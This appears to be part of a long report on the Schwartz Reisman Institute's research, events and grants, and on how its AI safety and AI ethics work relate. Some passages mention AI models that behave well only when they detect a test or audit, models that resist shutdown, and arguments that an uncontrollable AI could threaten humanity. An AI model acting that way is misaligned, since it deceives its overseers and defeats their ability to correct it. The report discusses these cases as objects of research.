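Duvenaud and his colleagues looked for solutions in a series of workshops on society after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The Schwartz Reisman Institute supported the first, in July 2025. According to the institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, researchers from fields including machine learning, law, political science and AI governance gave thirteen talks.

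The best exchange was about whether competition forces states to mistreat their citizens. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, argued that it sometimes does and gave historical examples. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, answered with a mathematical model in which two competing states can both keep protecting their citizens' welfare. It would be useful to know whether the result holds with more than two states.

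Other speakers asked whether kind societies can survive competition with ruthless ones, and which AI tools help citizens more than governments. Kirthana Singh Khurana, of the University of British Columbia's law faculty, compared AI systems with corporations, which also must be made to serve the public. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed filling the internet with examples of AI behaving well, so that future models would learn from them. Grosse's finding about Hal gives that idea some support, but it also suggests a few good stories wouldn't be enough.

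Duvenaud told SRI that he still hadn't heard an especially plausible path to a future in which AGI exists and human interests are respected. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* contains the same remarks and adds, in a line SRI left out of its article, that the best plan still seems to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

A second workshop took place in San Diego in December 2025. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* included the economist Anton Korinek on the economics of AI and Beren Millidge on whether competition can produce values that people would recognise. Participants thought a proper basic income for the whole world, an obvious remedy for lost wages, would be enormously expensive.

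The organisers planned a third workshop for May 2026 in Berkeley. Its topics, listed in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, included how political systems could adapt when they no longer need people and where AI systems would get their beliefs. Speakers were to include Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, and David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and would discuss how to pause AGI development.

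It is hard to trace finished research to these events. MacInnes published on competition between states in 2024, before the first workshop, and *Gradual Disempowerment* cites that work. The Claude study brought Duvenaud back together with Raymond Douglas, his co-author on the 2025 paper, but they could have written it without any workshop. A young field may need several years of meetings before it produces papers that wouldn't otherwise exist.

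### Social science without SRI's ethics scholars

*Gradual Disempowerment* brings social science into research on catastrophic risk. Its argument about the state relies on studies of taxation and oil economies, and its argument about culture on research into how ideas spread. If this literature is wrong about why governments serve their citizens, a large part of the paper's argument fails. But risk researchers chose the question and used other fields' findings to answer it, and none of the six authors listed an economics, politics or sociology department as an affiliation.

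The workshops went further, because economists, lawyers and political scientists could object in person. Even so, most people at the first one already took AGI seriously, and its questions were mostly about humanity as a whole. The ethics researchers at SRI would probably ask which people lose influence first. A government that needs fewer workers might stop listening to disabled people and recent immigrants long before it stopped listening to shareholders. *Gradual Disempowerment* has little on the order in which groups lose influence, although that order would affect who could still organise resistance.

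There is no sign that SRI's own ethics scholars had a leading part in this work. Of the thirteen speakers in July 2025, SRI's article identified only MacInnes with the University of Toronto. Beth Coleman, who leads SRI's group on trust, didn't speak, and neither did Karina Vold, who works on both AI safety and bias. They may have been in the audience or helped informally. By 2026, Vold was co-leading a new partnership on racism in AI, which SRI announced as a separate project.

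## The institute's projects on trust, racism, rights and public opinion

In September 2025, Coleman started SRI's AI and Trust Working Group, which has 65 members from universities, companies, governments and civil society. It is one of five SRI projects that deal mainly with AI in ordinary use. The others are a partnership on racism, a network on human rights, an international opinion survey and a programme that teaches ethics to computer science students.

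### How people come to trust AI

Coleman, who studies technology, cities and the arts, began with a group of ten. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI working group investigating the concept of trust from across disciplinary perspectives*, the group's members disagreed about whether anyone can trust AI at all. Rachel Katz, a doctoral student who studies therapy apps that work without a clinician, thought people cannot. Leo Huang, a doctoral student in psychology, wanted to find out whether people could have useful relationships with AI agents when friends and family fall short.

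The ten planned to publish a paper by the end of summer 2024. It was still unfinished in February 2025, when SRI held a roundtable on it in Paris (Black Research Network, 2025). The white paper appeared in 2026. It compares how different disciplines understand trust and sets out six principles for how people build, maintain and break it. Its main claim is that an AI system does not earn trust through reliable performance alone. In *Building Trustworthy AI*, Reyes shared a summary that defines trust as "an ongoing relational process" linking a system's performance to its social legitimacy.

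Suppose a tax agency uses a tool that flags 2,000 people for fraud and is right about 95% of them. The other 100 are innocent. If the agency won't explain its accusations or hear appeals, those 100 people have no way to clear their names. A better tool might halve their number, but the remaining 50 would still have no recourse. The white paper's view implies that the agency should fix its appeals process as well as the tool.

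Trust is an attitude people have, while trustworthiness is a quality of the system and the institution that runs it. People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, as when someone follows a chatbot's confident but wrong medical advice, and they can distrust one that does. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *The Missing Pillar*, applied this distinction to Canada's new AI strategy and complained that the government was paying for signals of trust instead of trustworthiness. A certificate on a bad product, for example, would increase trust and make people worse off.

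The larger working group divides its members among AI governance, law and rights, and the wellbeing of communities. Its members include a mathematician, a professor of religion, a director of AI ethics at a bank and a lawyer at the AI company Cohere. The group held a workshop in March 2026, with one session on mapping trust and another on solutions. It plans to produce case studies, policy proposals and co-written publications.

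The group has some contact with safety research. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI & Trust Working Group* page lists "alignment, authority, and control" among the topics of the group's monthly meetings, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme as a sponsor. Atrisha Sarkar, who worked with Hadfield on how agents recognise a legitimate institution, was one of the group's ten original members. But neither Grosse nor Duvenaud is among its 65 members.

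Safety researchers could raise a problem for any account in which people learn to trust a system through experience. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass every check for months, and people would come to trust it for the wrong reason. A study of what evidence should persuade a hospital to rely on an AI agent would need both Coleman's colleagues, who know how institutions earn trust, and the safety chairs, who know how a model can look better than it is.

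### Vold and Harris on existential risk

Karina Vold's work may connect the two communities, since she has written about human extinction and also co-leads the partnership on racism. She told the Future of Life Institute, for its page *Karina Vold*, that she cares about existential safety because human life is precarious, and that such questions kept her awake as a child. She wrote her main work on the subject in 2019 for other philosophers and academics, who she thought still needed convincing.

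In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) distinguish three sources of danger. An accidental risk comes from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended. A structural risk comes from the way AI changes its surroundings, as when countries rush to build weapons because they fear falling behind. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Vold and Harris think AI is more likely to cause extinction indirectly, for instance by ruining the conditions people need to live, than by killing everyone itself.

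They spend most of the chapter on accidents, because they consider the problem of controlling a superior intelligence new to AI. They found that its defenders had rarely set out the argument step by step, so they did it themselves. In simpler words, it runs:

1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence.
2. People may be unable to control such a system.
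3. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so an uncontrollable system could have goals that conflict with human values.
4. AI systems with very different final goals are likely to share some smaller goals that are bad for people.
5. It is therefore possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

The third step uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, such as curing cancer or counting blades of grass. The fourth uses his instrumental convergence thesis, which Hinton also relies on when he says that more control helps with nearly any goal.

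One route to a decisive advantage is an intelligence explosion, in which a system designs a better version of itself, that version designs a better one, and so on. Vold and Harris consider the objection that a system able to improve itself might not do so. They reply that greater intelligence would help it achieve almost any goal, so it would usually have a reason to try.

They also consider the objection that improvement may run into limits. Yoshua Bengio once suggested that problems might become so much more complex that every kind of intelligence reaches a limit. Whether endless self-improvement leads to an explosion in capability depends on the rate of improvement. If each version is 10% more capable than the last, capability explodes, and the fiftieth version is about 117 times as capable as the original. But if the first redesign adds 50% of the original's capability, and each later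 one adds half as much as the one before, the system keeps improving forever without becoming twice as capable as the original.

The argument supports a modest conclusion. Vold and Harris say they are not assigning probabilities, and the fifth step is only that a dangerous system is possible. The third step shows that a capable system could have bad goals, but not that its designers would fail to give it good ones. The argument is enough to justify research on the problem, but a government deciding how much to spend on it would want to know how likely each step is.

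### Racism in AI systems

The partnership on racism, Algorithmic Bias in Canada, starts from harm that has already happened. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *When the algorithm is wrong* opens with three Black Americans whom facial recognition software wrongly linked to crimes. One of them, Robert Williams, spent 30 hours in custody for a crime someone else committed.

The article also gives a failure rate of up to 35% for Black women, without a source. The number probably comes from a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. Police software does a different task, matching a face against a database, so the figure is weak evidence of how often police systems fail, and the wrongful arrests are better evidence of the harm.

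Vold started the project because few people working on algorithmic bias had a background in the philosophy of race or knew the history behind the data. She attributes the bias partly to training data. Language models learn from the whole internet, including its prejudices, while developers train facial recognition on selected photographs, mostly of white people. An AI system can also discriminate without any information about race if it uses a proxy, a fact that predicts race. Vold, whose family is Mexican-American, gives the example of postal codes in Los Angeles, where property owners long refused to rent or sell to people of Mexican descent in many neighbourhoods.

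An invented example shows how a proxy works. Two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 loan applicants. In the first, 800 are Mexican-American, and in the second, 100 are. A lender's model ignores race but approves 40% of applicants in the first neighbourhood and 70% in the second. Within each neighbourhood it treats both groups alike. Overall it approves

(320 + 70) ÷ 900 = 43% of Mexican-American applicants

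(80 + 630) ÷ 1,100 = 65% of everyone else

Deleting race from the data therefore doesn't remove the gap. It also makes the gap harder to find, because an auditor needs to know applicants' race to calculate these figures.

Vold's three co-leaders, William Paris, Sergio Tenenbaum and Miron Clay-Gilmore, are also philosophers. The project's sponsors include SRI, the First Nations organisation Chiefs of Ontario and the data office of the telephone company TELUS. The project runs fortnightly talks. One speaker, the Calgary law professor Gideon Christian, was among 60 people who signed an open letter asking the government to add Black experts to its AI task force. The government added a Black law student on the day the signatories sent the letter. Christian called this "not really representation" in National Magazine's *A clear act of tokenism*.

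Vold's two lines of work could share concepts, because the categories in her chapter with Harris fit facial recognition quite well. A false match is an accident in their sense, and using the software to harass a neighbourhood is misuse. If cheap cameras lead police to watch some communities constantly, that is a structural change. Clay-Gilmore's work on AI in policing and counterinsurgency is another possible link, since he speaks of "a crisis of human autonomy" and Vold and Harris worry in their chapter about people losing control.

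But so far, the two lines of work are connected much more by a common author than by common concepts. The partnership explains racism mostly through history, data and the people who choose the data, while the chapter explains extinction mostly through the goals of a future superior system. The postal code example, for instance, does not depend on the orthogonality thesis.

Other researchers have connected Vold's two subjects more directly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that AI can contribute to existential risk without any hypothetical future capabilities. The paper examines present technologies and problems, including social media recommendations, surveillance and cyberwarfare. SRI faculty affiliate Travis LaCroix argues in a recent book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, that alignment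 has to address power, justice and whose values count. Vold could use either approach to connect her subjects.

### A survey in 21 countries

SRI studied public attitudes toward AI with Peter Loewen's Policy, Elections and Representation Lab. Their May 2024 report, *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence*, is based on more than 23,000 responses from 21 countries in 12 languages, an average of about 1,100 per country. In a random sample of that size, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is precise enough to compare countries, but results are much less precise for small groups within a country, who may be the people most exposed to discrimination.

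Stanford's 2024 AI Index included some of the findings. Across the 21 countries, 63% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT, and about half of those used it at least once a week. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because far more people use such tools. Much of the report's subject matter belongs to AI ethics, since its commentaries discussed consumer use, justice and labour.

In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Canada ranked 42nd of the 47 for trust and 44th for AI literacy. Bélisle-Pipon notes that the Canadian government cites these figures in its AI strategy. A low ranking for trust is not necessarily a problem, because people are right to distrust an unreliable AI system, and a campaign to raise their trust in it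 would do harm.

### Ethics lessons for programmers

The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative puts ethics lessons into ordinary computer science courses, so students consider the ethical questions a technique raises while they learn it. The computer scientists Sheila McIlraith, Diane Horton and David Liu lead it with the philosopher Steven Coyne. The programme reaches thousands of Toronto undergraduates a year, and other science and engineering departments are trying it out. In 2025 the Schwartz Reisman Institute announced a teaching fellowship for the philosophy graduate students who help teach it.

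A lesson of this kind could build on the priority queue, a standard way for a program to decide which item to handle next. Students might write one for a hospital waiting list that scores each patient as

urgency + *w* × months waited

where the programmer chooses *w*. Patient A has an urgency of 8 and has waited one month. Patient B has an urgency of 6 and has waited five months. If *w* is 0.25, A scores 8.25 and B scores 7.25, so A goes first. If *w* is 1, A scores 9 and B scores 11, so B goes first. The order changes at *w* = 0.5.

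Both versions of the program work, and the student cannot find out which *w* is right by testing the code. The class could discuss whether a long wait gives someone a stronger claim, and who should decide. Students might also notice that the number of months waited depends on when a patient first saw a doctor, which puts people without a family doctor at a disadvantage. A separate ethics course could raise the same questions, but students might not connect them with a number in their own code.

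Enrolment figures don't measure whether the programme changes what students do. A good evaluation would take similar classes, some with the lesson and some without, and months later give them all a programming task containing an ethical problem that nobody had pointed out. A survey at the end of the lesson would be easier to run, but students would know what answers their teachers hoped for.

The programme could also serve both research communities. The Schwartz Reisman Institute lists AI safety, privacy and misinformation among the challenges it prepares students for, and McIlraith does safety research herself. Teaching students to ask what a waiting list's score leaves out also introduces them to why reward functions go wrong.

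### Human rights and AI personhood

Anna Su, a legal scholar, convenes the Rights and AI Network, SRI's newest group of this kind. The network starts from the premise that human rights law assumes people make the decisions. If an official wrongly refuses someone asylum, a lawyer can question the official's reasons, but an AI system may have no reasons that a court can examine. Applications to join closed on September 17, 2026. Members will meet monthly through the winter of 2027 and hold a workshop that summer.

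The network has four streams: the basic concepts of rights, the constitutional rules for digital power, the material conditions of AI, and new claims to rights, including AI personhood. Companies have legal personhood, which lets them own property, sign contracts and go to court. It does not require being human or having feelings. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that a growing number of organisations want to extend it to AI systems. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations".

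This stream is one of the best openings for joint work at SRI. For example, an AI agent with legal personhood could run a delivery company and fire a driver unfairly. The driver could sue and win, but the agent might have moved its money elsewhere, and the people who set it up might deny responsibility. A labour lawyer would worry about the driver, while a safety researcher would worry that the agent can now legally collect money and computing power. They might agree on requiring the agent to have a human owner who must pay its debts. They might also disagree, because that owner still might not be able to stop the agent.

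### Whether safety has crowded out ethics

*AI and the falling sky* also raises the complaint that existential risk draws attention away from present harms, and it warns of conflicts of interest when leading figures in technology dominate public debate on ethics. But attention to one may not reduce attention to the other. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

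An institute's money and senior posts are more limited than the public's concern, so safety work could still crowd out other projects at SRI. Given the safety chairs, the new strategy and the gift for Hinton's advocacy, an applicant with a project on racism might reasonably conclude that a safety project would have a better chance.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's projects suggest that its work extends well beyond AI safety. Of its eight research leads for 2025–26, only McIlraith had a project mainly about AI safety. Coleman's group grew from 10 members to 65 after Lie became director. The partnership on racism, Su's network and Regehr's campaign about children and AI have all become public since 2025, and Vold now co-leads a large grant on AI and human flourishing. The institute also reported a project on culturally suitable AI for mental health care in Bangladesh. In 2026 its researchers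 had 13 papers at the main conference on fairness and accountability, and 22 of them took part in the largest meeting of scholars who study science and technology in society.

The numbers of papers and projects do not show how much money ethics and safety each get. A working group that meets once a month costs far less than a laboratory, so SRI could start several while still moving most of its resources towards safety. A strong case that safety work is crowding out ethics work would still need an example of an ethics project that shrank or closed because SRI preferred a safety project, and the growth since 2024 suggests the opposite.

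The leaders of these projects come from a wider range of fields than SRI's leaders. The safety discussion group is open to anyone, so the last column lists people whose research includes AI safety.

| Project | Fields of its leaders | Safety researchers with a named part |
|---|---|---|
| AI and Trust Working Group | Information, technology studies and the arts | Sarkar, in the original group of ten |
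| Algorithmic Bias in Canada | Philosophy | Vold |
| Global Public Opinion on AI | Political science | None among its leaders |
| Embedded Ethics Education Initiative | Computer science and philosophy | McIlraith |
| Rights and AI Network | Law | None among its leaders |

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's programme also helps to fund Coleman's group. That is good for research on trust, but it gives ethics researchers a reason to describe their projects as safety research. A study of whether tenants can challenge an automated eviction notice might easily fit that description. A history of the housing discrimination behind the data would be harder to present that way, although Vold thinks the field lacks that kind of knowledge.

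## Events, grants and co-authored papers

SRI holds an annual academic conference called Absolutely Interdisciplinary. The first took place online in November 2021 and the sixth in Toronto in May 2026. The programmes list the subjects SRI chose and the people it invited to discuss them, so they are a good place to look for contact between the risk and ethics communities.

### Pairs of speakers in 2021

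At its first conference, the Schwartz Reisman Institute paired leading AI researchers with scholars from other fields to discuss questions they had in common, rather than having them give separate talks as most conferences would. A moderator led each conversation, and the audience then joined in.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2021* (2021) lists four of these sessions. Joel Leibo, who worked on the berry experiment at DeepMind, and the anthropologist Sarah Mathew discussed the minimum a system needs to develop rules like human ones. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Johanna Thoma asked whether AI creates new ethical problems or only moves old ones into software. Jeff Clune, an AI researcher, and Deborah Gordon, a biologist who studies ants, compared the training of AI with the evolution of complex organisms. Moritz Hardt and Deirdre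 Mulligan discussed fairness in machine learning.

The conference's theme, human and machine normativity, came from Hadfield's own research. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary conference sets out to explore new connections* (2021), she said before the event that the problems ranged from cooperation and fairness to how a system can justify a decision with serious consequences. In one panel, the founders of the Cooperative AI Foundation and of the journal *Collective Intelligence* described new funding for interdisciplinary teams and a new place for them to publish.

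The pairs combined different disciplines more than different concerns. Hardt is a computer scientist and Mulligan trained as a lawyer, so they could explain to each other why a mathematical definition of fairness may leave out what a court would care about. But both already studied the harm that automated decisions do now. A session that combined different concerns might have paired Hardt with someone who studies deceptive models, to discuss a lending model that treats applicants fairly only while it detects an audit.

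### Thirteen sessions compared

The count below sorts the main sessions of the 2021, 2025 and 2026 conferences by their published titles and summaries. A session counts as being about catastrophic risk if its title or summary mentions extinction, a loss of human control or the dangers of the most capable systems in particular. It counts as being about present harm if its title or summary mentions problems with AI in ordinary use, such as bias, lost privacy, false information or unclear responsibility for decisions. A session that mentions both counts under "both". The count leaves out graduate workshops, opening remarks, the 2021 panel on funding and publishing, and a performance in which actors spoke Shakespearean lines as a language model produced them.

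| Conference | Catastrophic risk | Present harm | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The 2021 sessions on fairness and computational ethics count as present harm. The computational ethics session is included because, according to its summary, algorithms blur who is responsible for an outcome. The 2025 programme of the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary* was mostly about risk, with a panel on governing the most advanced models, a keynote on regulating AI by the computing power it uses, and Duvenaud's keynote on gradual disempowerment. The exception was a panel on who is responsible for the actions of AI agents.

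The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2026* (2026) lists a keynote by the journalist Kashmir Hill on people's relationships with chatbots, followed by sessions on companionship and persuasion, evaluating AI's mental abilities, trust, and misinformation. Neither safety chair was among the 14 speakers.

The session on evaluation, "Benchmarking minds", was hard to classify. José Hernández-Orallo, who works on AI evaluation, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière discussed how to identify the cognitive capacities of general-purpose AI systems, with Vold moderating. The summary ends with the question of what this means for "safety, trust, and alignment" but doesn't mention a particular danger, so the session counts under neither concern. A more generous rule would count it under both, because a test for unintended abilities would help safety researchers and a test of whether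 a chatbot understands a patient's question would help a hospital. Even then, only one session in 13 would have covered both concerns.

The trust session was also fairly hard to classify. It discussed AI agents and democratic oversight, which would interest a risk researcher too, but its examples came from healthcare, public administration and the courts.

In *Absolutely Interdisciplinary returns this spring to explore new frontiers in AI research*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute presented its 2025 conference as a chance to tackle "both immediate and long-term risks". The programme covered both, but in separate sessions. A year later the focus had shifted from mostly risk to mostly present harm, although the institute's strategy now listed safe AI first. Three programmes are too few to show a trend, but they do not suggest that safety has come to dominate the conference.

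### What the summaries leave out

Counting summaries can miss what people said. The 2025 panel on advanced models brought together the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has argued elsewhere that existential risk could build up from many smaller social harms, and the computer scientist Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2025 explores new frontiers in AI research* (2025), Rajkumar called centralisation "an enormous issue". He said that the United States had 75% of the world's AI computing power and China had 15%, and doubted that Canada could build data centres as quickly as the United Arab Emirates. Ethics researchers also worry about a few companies and countries controlling AI, so the panel probably came closer to covering both existential risk and social harms than its summary did.

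Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, gave the keynote on computing power. Some laws and proposals single out models whose training used more than a set amount of computing. Hooker argued that this threshold is an increasingly poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, developers could match the weakest model the law originally covered with 1.25 × 10²⁵ calculations, an eighth of the limit, and the law would not cover their new models.

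Grosse, who researches catastrophic risk, moderated Hooker's talk and so had to deal with criticism of a tool that many people in his field support. The criticism was useful, but it was about how to regulate powerful models and had little to do with discrimination or privacy.

In 2026, one session on present harm also included evidence relevant to risk. The psychologist Thomas Costello, who studies how conversations with AI can change people's belief in conspiracy theories, spoke with Anat Perry, who studies empathy. Hinton argues that nobody could switch off a superintelligence because it would be extremely persuasive. Experiments like Costello's could show how persuasive present systems are, and whether people resist more when a chatbot asks them to act against their own interests. Costello and a safety researcher could design such a study together.

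Lie told the 2025 audience that engineers often hesitate to work with lawyers, but that both solve problems, engineers with technology and lawyers with language. He had learned this from working with Lisa Austin, and he hoped people at the conference would make similar connections. His example is useful to a lawyer who has never worked with an engineer, but less useful to a safety researcher and an ethics researcher who disagree about which problem to solve.

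### Seminars and other events

Three talks in SRI's weekly seminar series, all from the year ending in September 2026, also addressed either catastrophic risk or present harm, but not both. In one, in October 2025, Duvenaud spoke about testing models for dangerous capabilities, which counts as catastrophic risk under the conference rule. In another, in September 2026, the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum discussed what SRI's *Platform Extractivism* page calls the bystander privacy problem, which counts as present harm.

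The political scientist Semra Sevi spoke in November 2025 about chatbots that advise young voters. The Schwartz Reisman Institute announced her talk under a title saying that the chatbots "inform but seldom sway" these voters. She and her colleagues had tested a chatbot with nearly 2,900 people under 35 who supported no party, and found that it considerably improved their political knowledge. Her talk counts as neither, because its title describes a benefit and little persuasion. Three talks are too few to show the balance of a whole season.

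SRI also supports larger public events. It was a presenting sponsor of "Who's Afraid of AI?", a University of Toronto conference in October 2025 where Hinton and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li were the main speakers. Artists, engineers and scholars discussed how AI is affecting culture and creativity. An event like this gives Hinton's warnings a wider audience but doesn't require participants to produce research together.

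In spring 2026 the Schwartz Reisman Institute hosted Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* criticises OpenAI. Legal scholar Anna Su interviewed her at a masterclass in the law faculty, and Nathalie Smuha, also a legal scholar, moderated her evening lecture. Hao called for more accountability and for AI that uses fewer resources.

The graduate fellows may be mixing safety and ethics more than their professors do. Their 2021 workshop had six talks on subjects such as the people paid to label training data, digital citizenship and the detection of hateful text, all closer to ethics than to safety. Their April 2026 workshop, "Designing Responsible Futures", covered community participation, worker-led governance, democratic principles and operational safety, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. But "operational safety" may well mean keeping ordinary systems reliable, which is how Lie often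 uses the word "safety", so the change could be smaller than it looks.

### A panel on safety and ethics

Grosse, McIlraith and Sedef Kocak, who directs professional development in AI at the Vector Institute, discussed both subjects on a panel that Vold moderated. The panel was part of a two-day hackathon and symposium on responsible collaboration between people and language models, which SRI sponsored with the university's Data Sciences Institute. The event took place one October, after Grosse had become a chair.

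The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics during panel discussion* reports that McIlraith began by discussing what "safety" means. Many computer scientists associate the word with systems that must not fail, like those that control a nuclear power station. She said AI safety was quite different, and set herself the higher standard of AI that lets people live with dignity and purpose and contribute to society. A system that ran a warehouse without a single accident would still fall short of her standard if it left workers with nothing to do except obey a headset.

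Vold then asked about AI in popular culture. Kocak thought films and news stories were useful because they show what people might fear as well as what the technology could do for them. Grosse said the early reasoning about AI risk came from philosophy, not from science fiction as is commonly believed. He explained that researchers couldn't run experiments on a system that didn't exist yet, but they could imagine an AI with one particular role, suppose that everything it did served that role, and work out what might follow. Vold had set out an argument of this kind in her chapter with Harris.

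The panel then discussed models that become misaligned, bias in the training of language models, and safeguards for models with potentially catastrophic capabilities. On safeguards, Grosse said that "developers saying, 'Trust us' is not sufficient" and that researchers would need new ideas to make a convincing case. The same principle applies to bias, so a bank that says its lending model is fair should have to show its evidence and let outsiders check it.

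SRI's article doesn't report anyone making that connection. It quotes the speakers' answers one after another, with no replies or disagreements, though a short article could easily leave those out. The choice of panellists also made agreement more likely. McIlraith and Vold already work on both subjects, and nobody on the panel worked mainly on discrimination or privacy. Someone who did might have objected to time spent on extinction.

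### What SRI promised its donors

The gift agreement with Schwartz and Reisman set numerical targets, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute published in an appendix to its 2021 plan. SRI does not appear to have published annual reports showing whether it met them, and the public evidence covers only some of them. It planned to give the Council of Deans a progress report in autumn 2021, so the university may have unpublished figures.

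| Target in the gift agreement | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| 50 papers and one book a year within three years | No annual total |
| At least 10 publications a year that pair a scientist with a social scientist or humanist | No annual total |
| $1 million a year in grants and other outside funding by year 3, $1.5 million by year 6 and $2 million by year 10 | Two recent grants that together average about C$3 million a year |
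| 50 affiliated scholars within ten years, up from 25 | More than 180 researchers, on a broad definition |
| 300 people registered for the conference each year, and 500 by year 5 | More than 270 participants in 2021 |
| One new course a year | No annual total |

SRI has almost certainly passed its target for affiliated scholars, although this is easy to do by affiliating more people. The first conference probably came close to its target or met it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New ideas and connections as Absolutely Interdisciplinary takes off* (2021) gives a count of participants, but people often register for online events without attending. SRI's account of the 2025 conference has no attendance figure to compare with the later target of 500.

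How close SRI comes to its year 6 grant target depends on how it counts shared grants. Counted in full, Lie's C$5.6 million grant averages C$1.4 million a year, slightly less than the target. But only six of the grant's 19 researchers are from SRI. If all 19 received equal shares, SRI's part would be about C$440,000 a year, and it would need at least three more grants like this one to meet the target.

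The agreement also set SRI annual targets of six international speakers, with an average audience of 100, and 50 local events, with an average of 50 people. That makes about 3,100 attendances a year, not counting the conference. An institute with such targets has good reason to keep adding talks, which are much easier to count than any collaborations that result.

SRI also chose some measures of its own, including the number of SRI-inspired policy designs that governments, companies or civil society groups adopt or try within five to seven years, starting in 2026. It is unclear whether this count should include California's SB 813, whose sponsor credited Hadfield and Clark's article but didn't mention SRI. The plan proposed looking for media mentions of SRI, which would reward publicity and could easily miss a law that used SRI's ideas without naming it.

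### Counting disciplines instead of concerns

Ten publications out of 51 is about 20%. The agreement also includes an increase "to 35 per cent" by the tenth year. The wording is unclear, but it may mean that 35% of SRI's publications should pair a scientist with a social scientist or humanist by then.

This target counts only the authors' disciplines, so it cannot show whether the risk and ethics communities work together. It would include a paper by a lawyer and a computer scientist on shutting down a runaway AI system, even if the paper contained nothing about present harm, but would exclude a paper by two computer scientists on a hidden fault that makes a model both discriminate and resist human control.

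The same problem appears with actual papers by people at SRI. The berry experiment paper would normally count because a legal scholar wrote it with computer scientists. The 2025 paper by Grosse, McIlraith and four others on tracing behaviour to training data would not count if all six were computer scientists, even though its method might one day help with both bias and deception.

The target made sense for its original purpose. Donors who want engineers to stop ignoring social scientists can reasonably ask for papers by both, and a university can check which departments the co-authors belong to without arguing about what a paper means. SRI similarly says that its research leads run interdisciplinary projects and turn research into material that policymakers, industry and the public can use. A research lead could do all of this well without ever co-writing a paper with anyone from the other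 community.

SRI could add a second measure by recording whether each paper addresses both a catastrophic risk and a present harm, and whether its authors include someone with earlier work on each. Somebody would have to read the papers, because authors who wanted credit might add a paragraph on fairness to a paper about superintelligence. One person could read a year's papers, about 50, in a few weeks.

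### Two large grants

The same test applies to SRI's two largest recently announced research grants. Lie's project on safe, secure and robust AI is large-scale interdisciplinary engineering, with fairness as one of several technical properties. A bank could use the results to build a lending model that attackers can't manipulate and that doesn't unfairly reject one group. Neither aim requires a view on whether AI could take over.

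The other project is about whether AI can support human flourishing. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the three-year, US$3.6 million project will look for ways to design AI for people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate satisfaction. Vold leads it with the Toronto computer scientist Ashton Anderson and Louis Tay, a psychologist at Purdue University.

| | Lie's project | Flourishing project |
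|---|---|---|
| Total | C$5.6 million over four years | US$3.6 million over three years |
| Average per year | C$1.4 million | US$1.2 million, or about C$1.7 million |
| Leaders | One computer security researcher, with 18 collaborators | A philosopher, a computer scientist and a psychologist |
| Main concern | Secure, reliable and fair systems | Users' long-term wellbeing |

The project on flourishing has more money per year, which is some evidence that funders will pay for large projects on topics other than secure and reliable systems. Part of that money may go to Purdue, so SRI's share could be smaller.

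The flourishing project also comes closer to a question that both communities need to answer, which is whether the AI products people rate highly are good for them. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion app every evening and gives it five stars, but after six months he sees his friends less often. The developer can record the stars within seconds, but a change in the man's friendships takes months to appear and may have other causes. A company that trains its model on ratings therefore rewards what it can easily measure.

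An ethics researcher would want to know who suffers from this and whether the company should be allowed to profit from it. An alignment researcher would see it as a test case for systems that pursue a stand-in for what people want. The study of Claude conversations that Duvenaud co-wrote is relevant to both researchers because it found that users tended to approve of conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices. If designers cannot get a chatbot to serve its users' long-term interests when they can ask those users questions, they will probably find it harder with systems that run whole companies.

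Vold is well placed to make the connection because she has worked on existential risk before. But SRI does not mention catastrophe in its summary of the project, and neither safety chair is among the project's leaders. The question could still be covered in the papers, since the project has only recently begun.

### Six papers

Co-authored papers are the most direct evidence of joint work. The table below lists six prominent examples from 2023 to 2026 by SRI's chairs, research leads, associate director and strategic advisor.

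| Publication | Authors with senior roles at SRI, now or later | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2023 | Grosse | Explaining a model's behaviour, including resistance to shutdown |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2023 | Hinton, McIlraith and Hadfield | Catastrophic risk, with some discussion of present harm |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Grosse and McIlraith | A more accurate method that could serve either concern |
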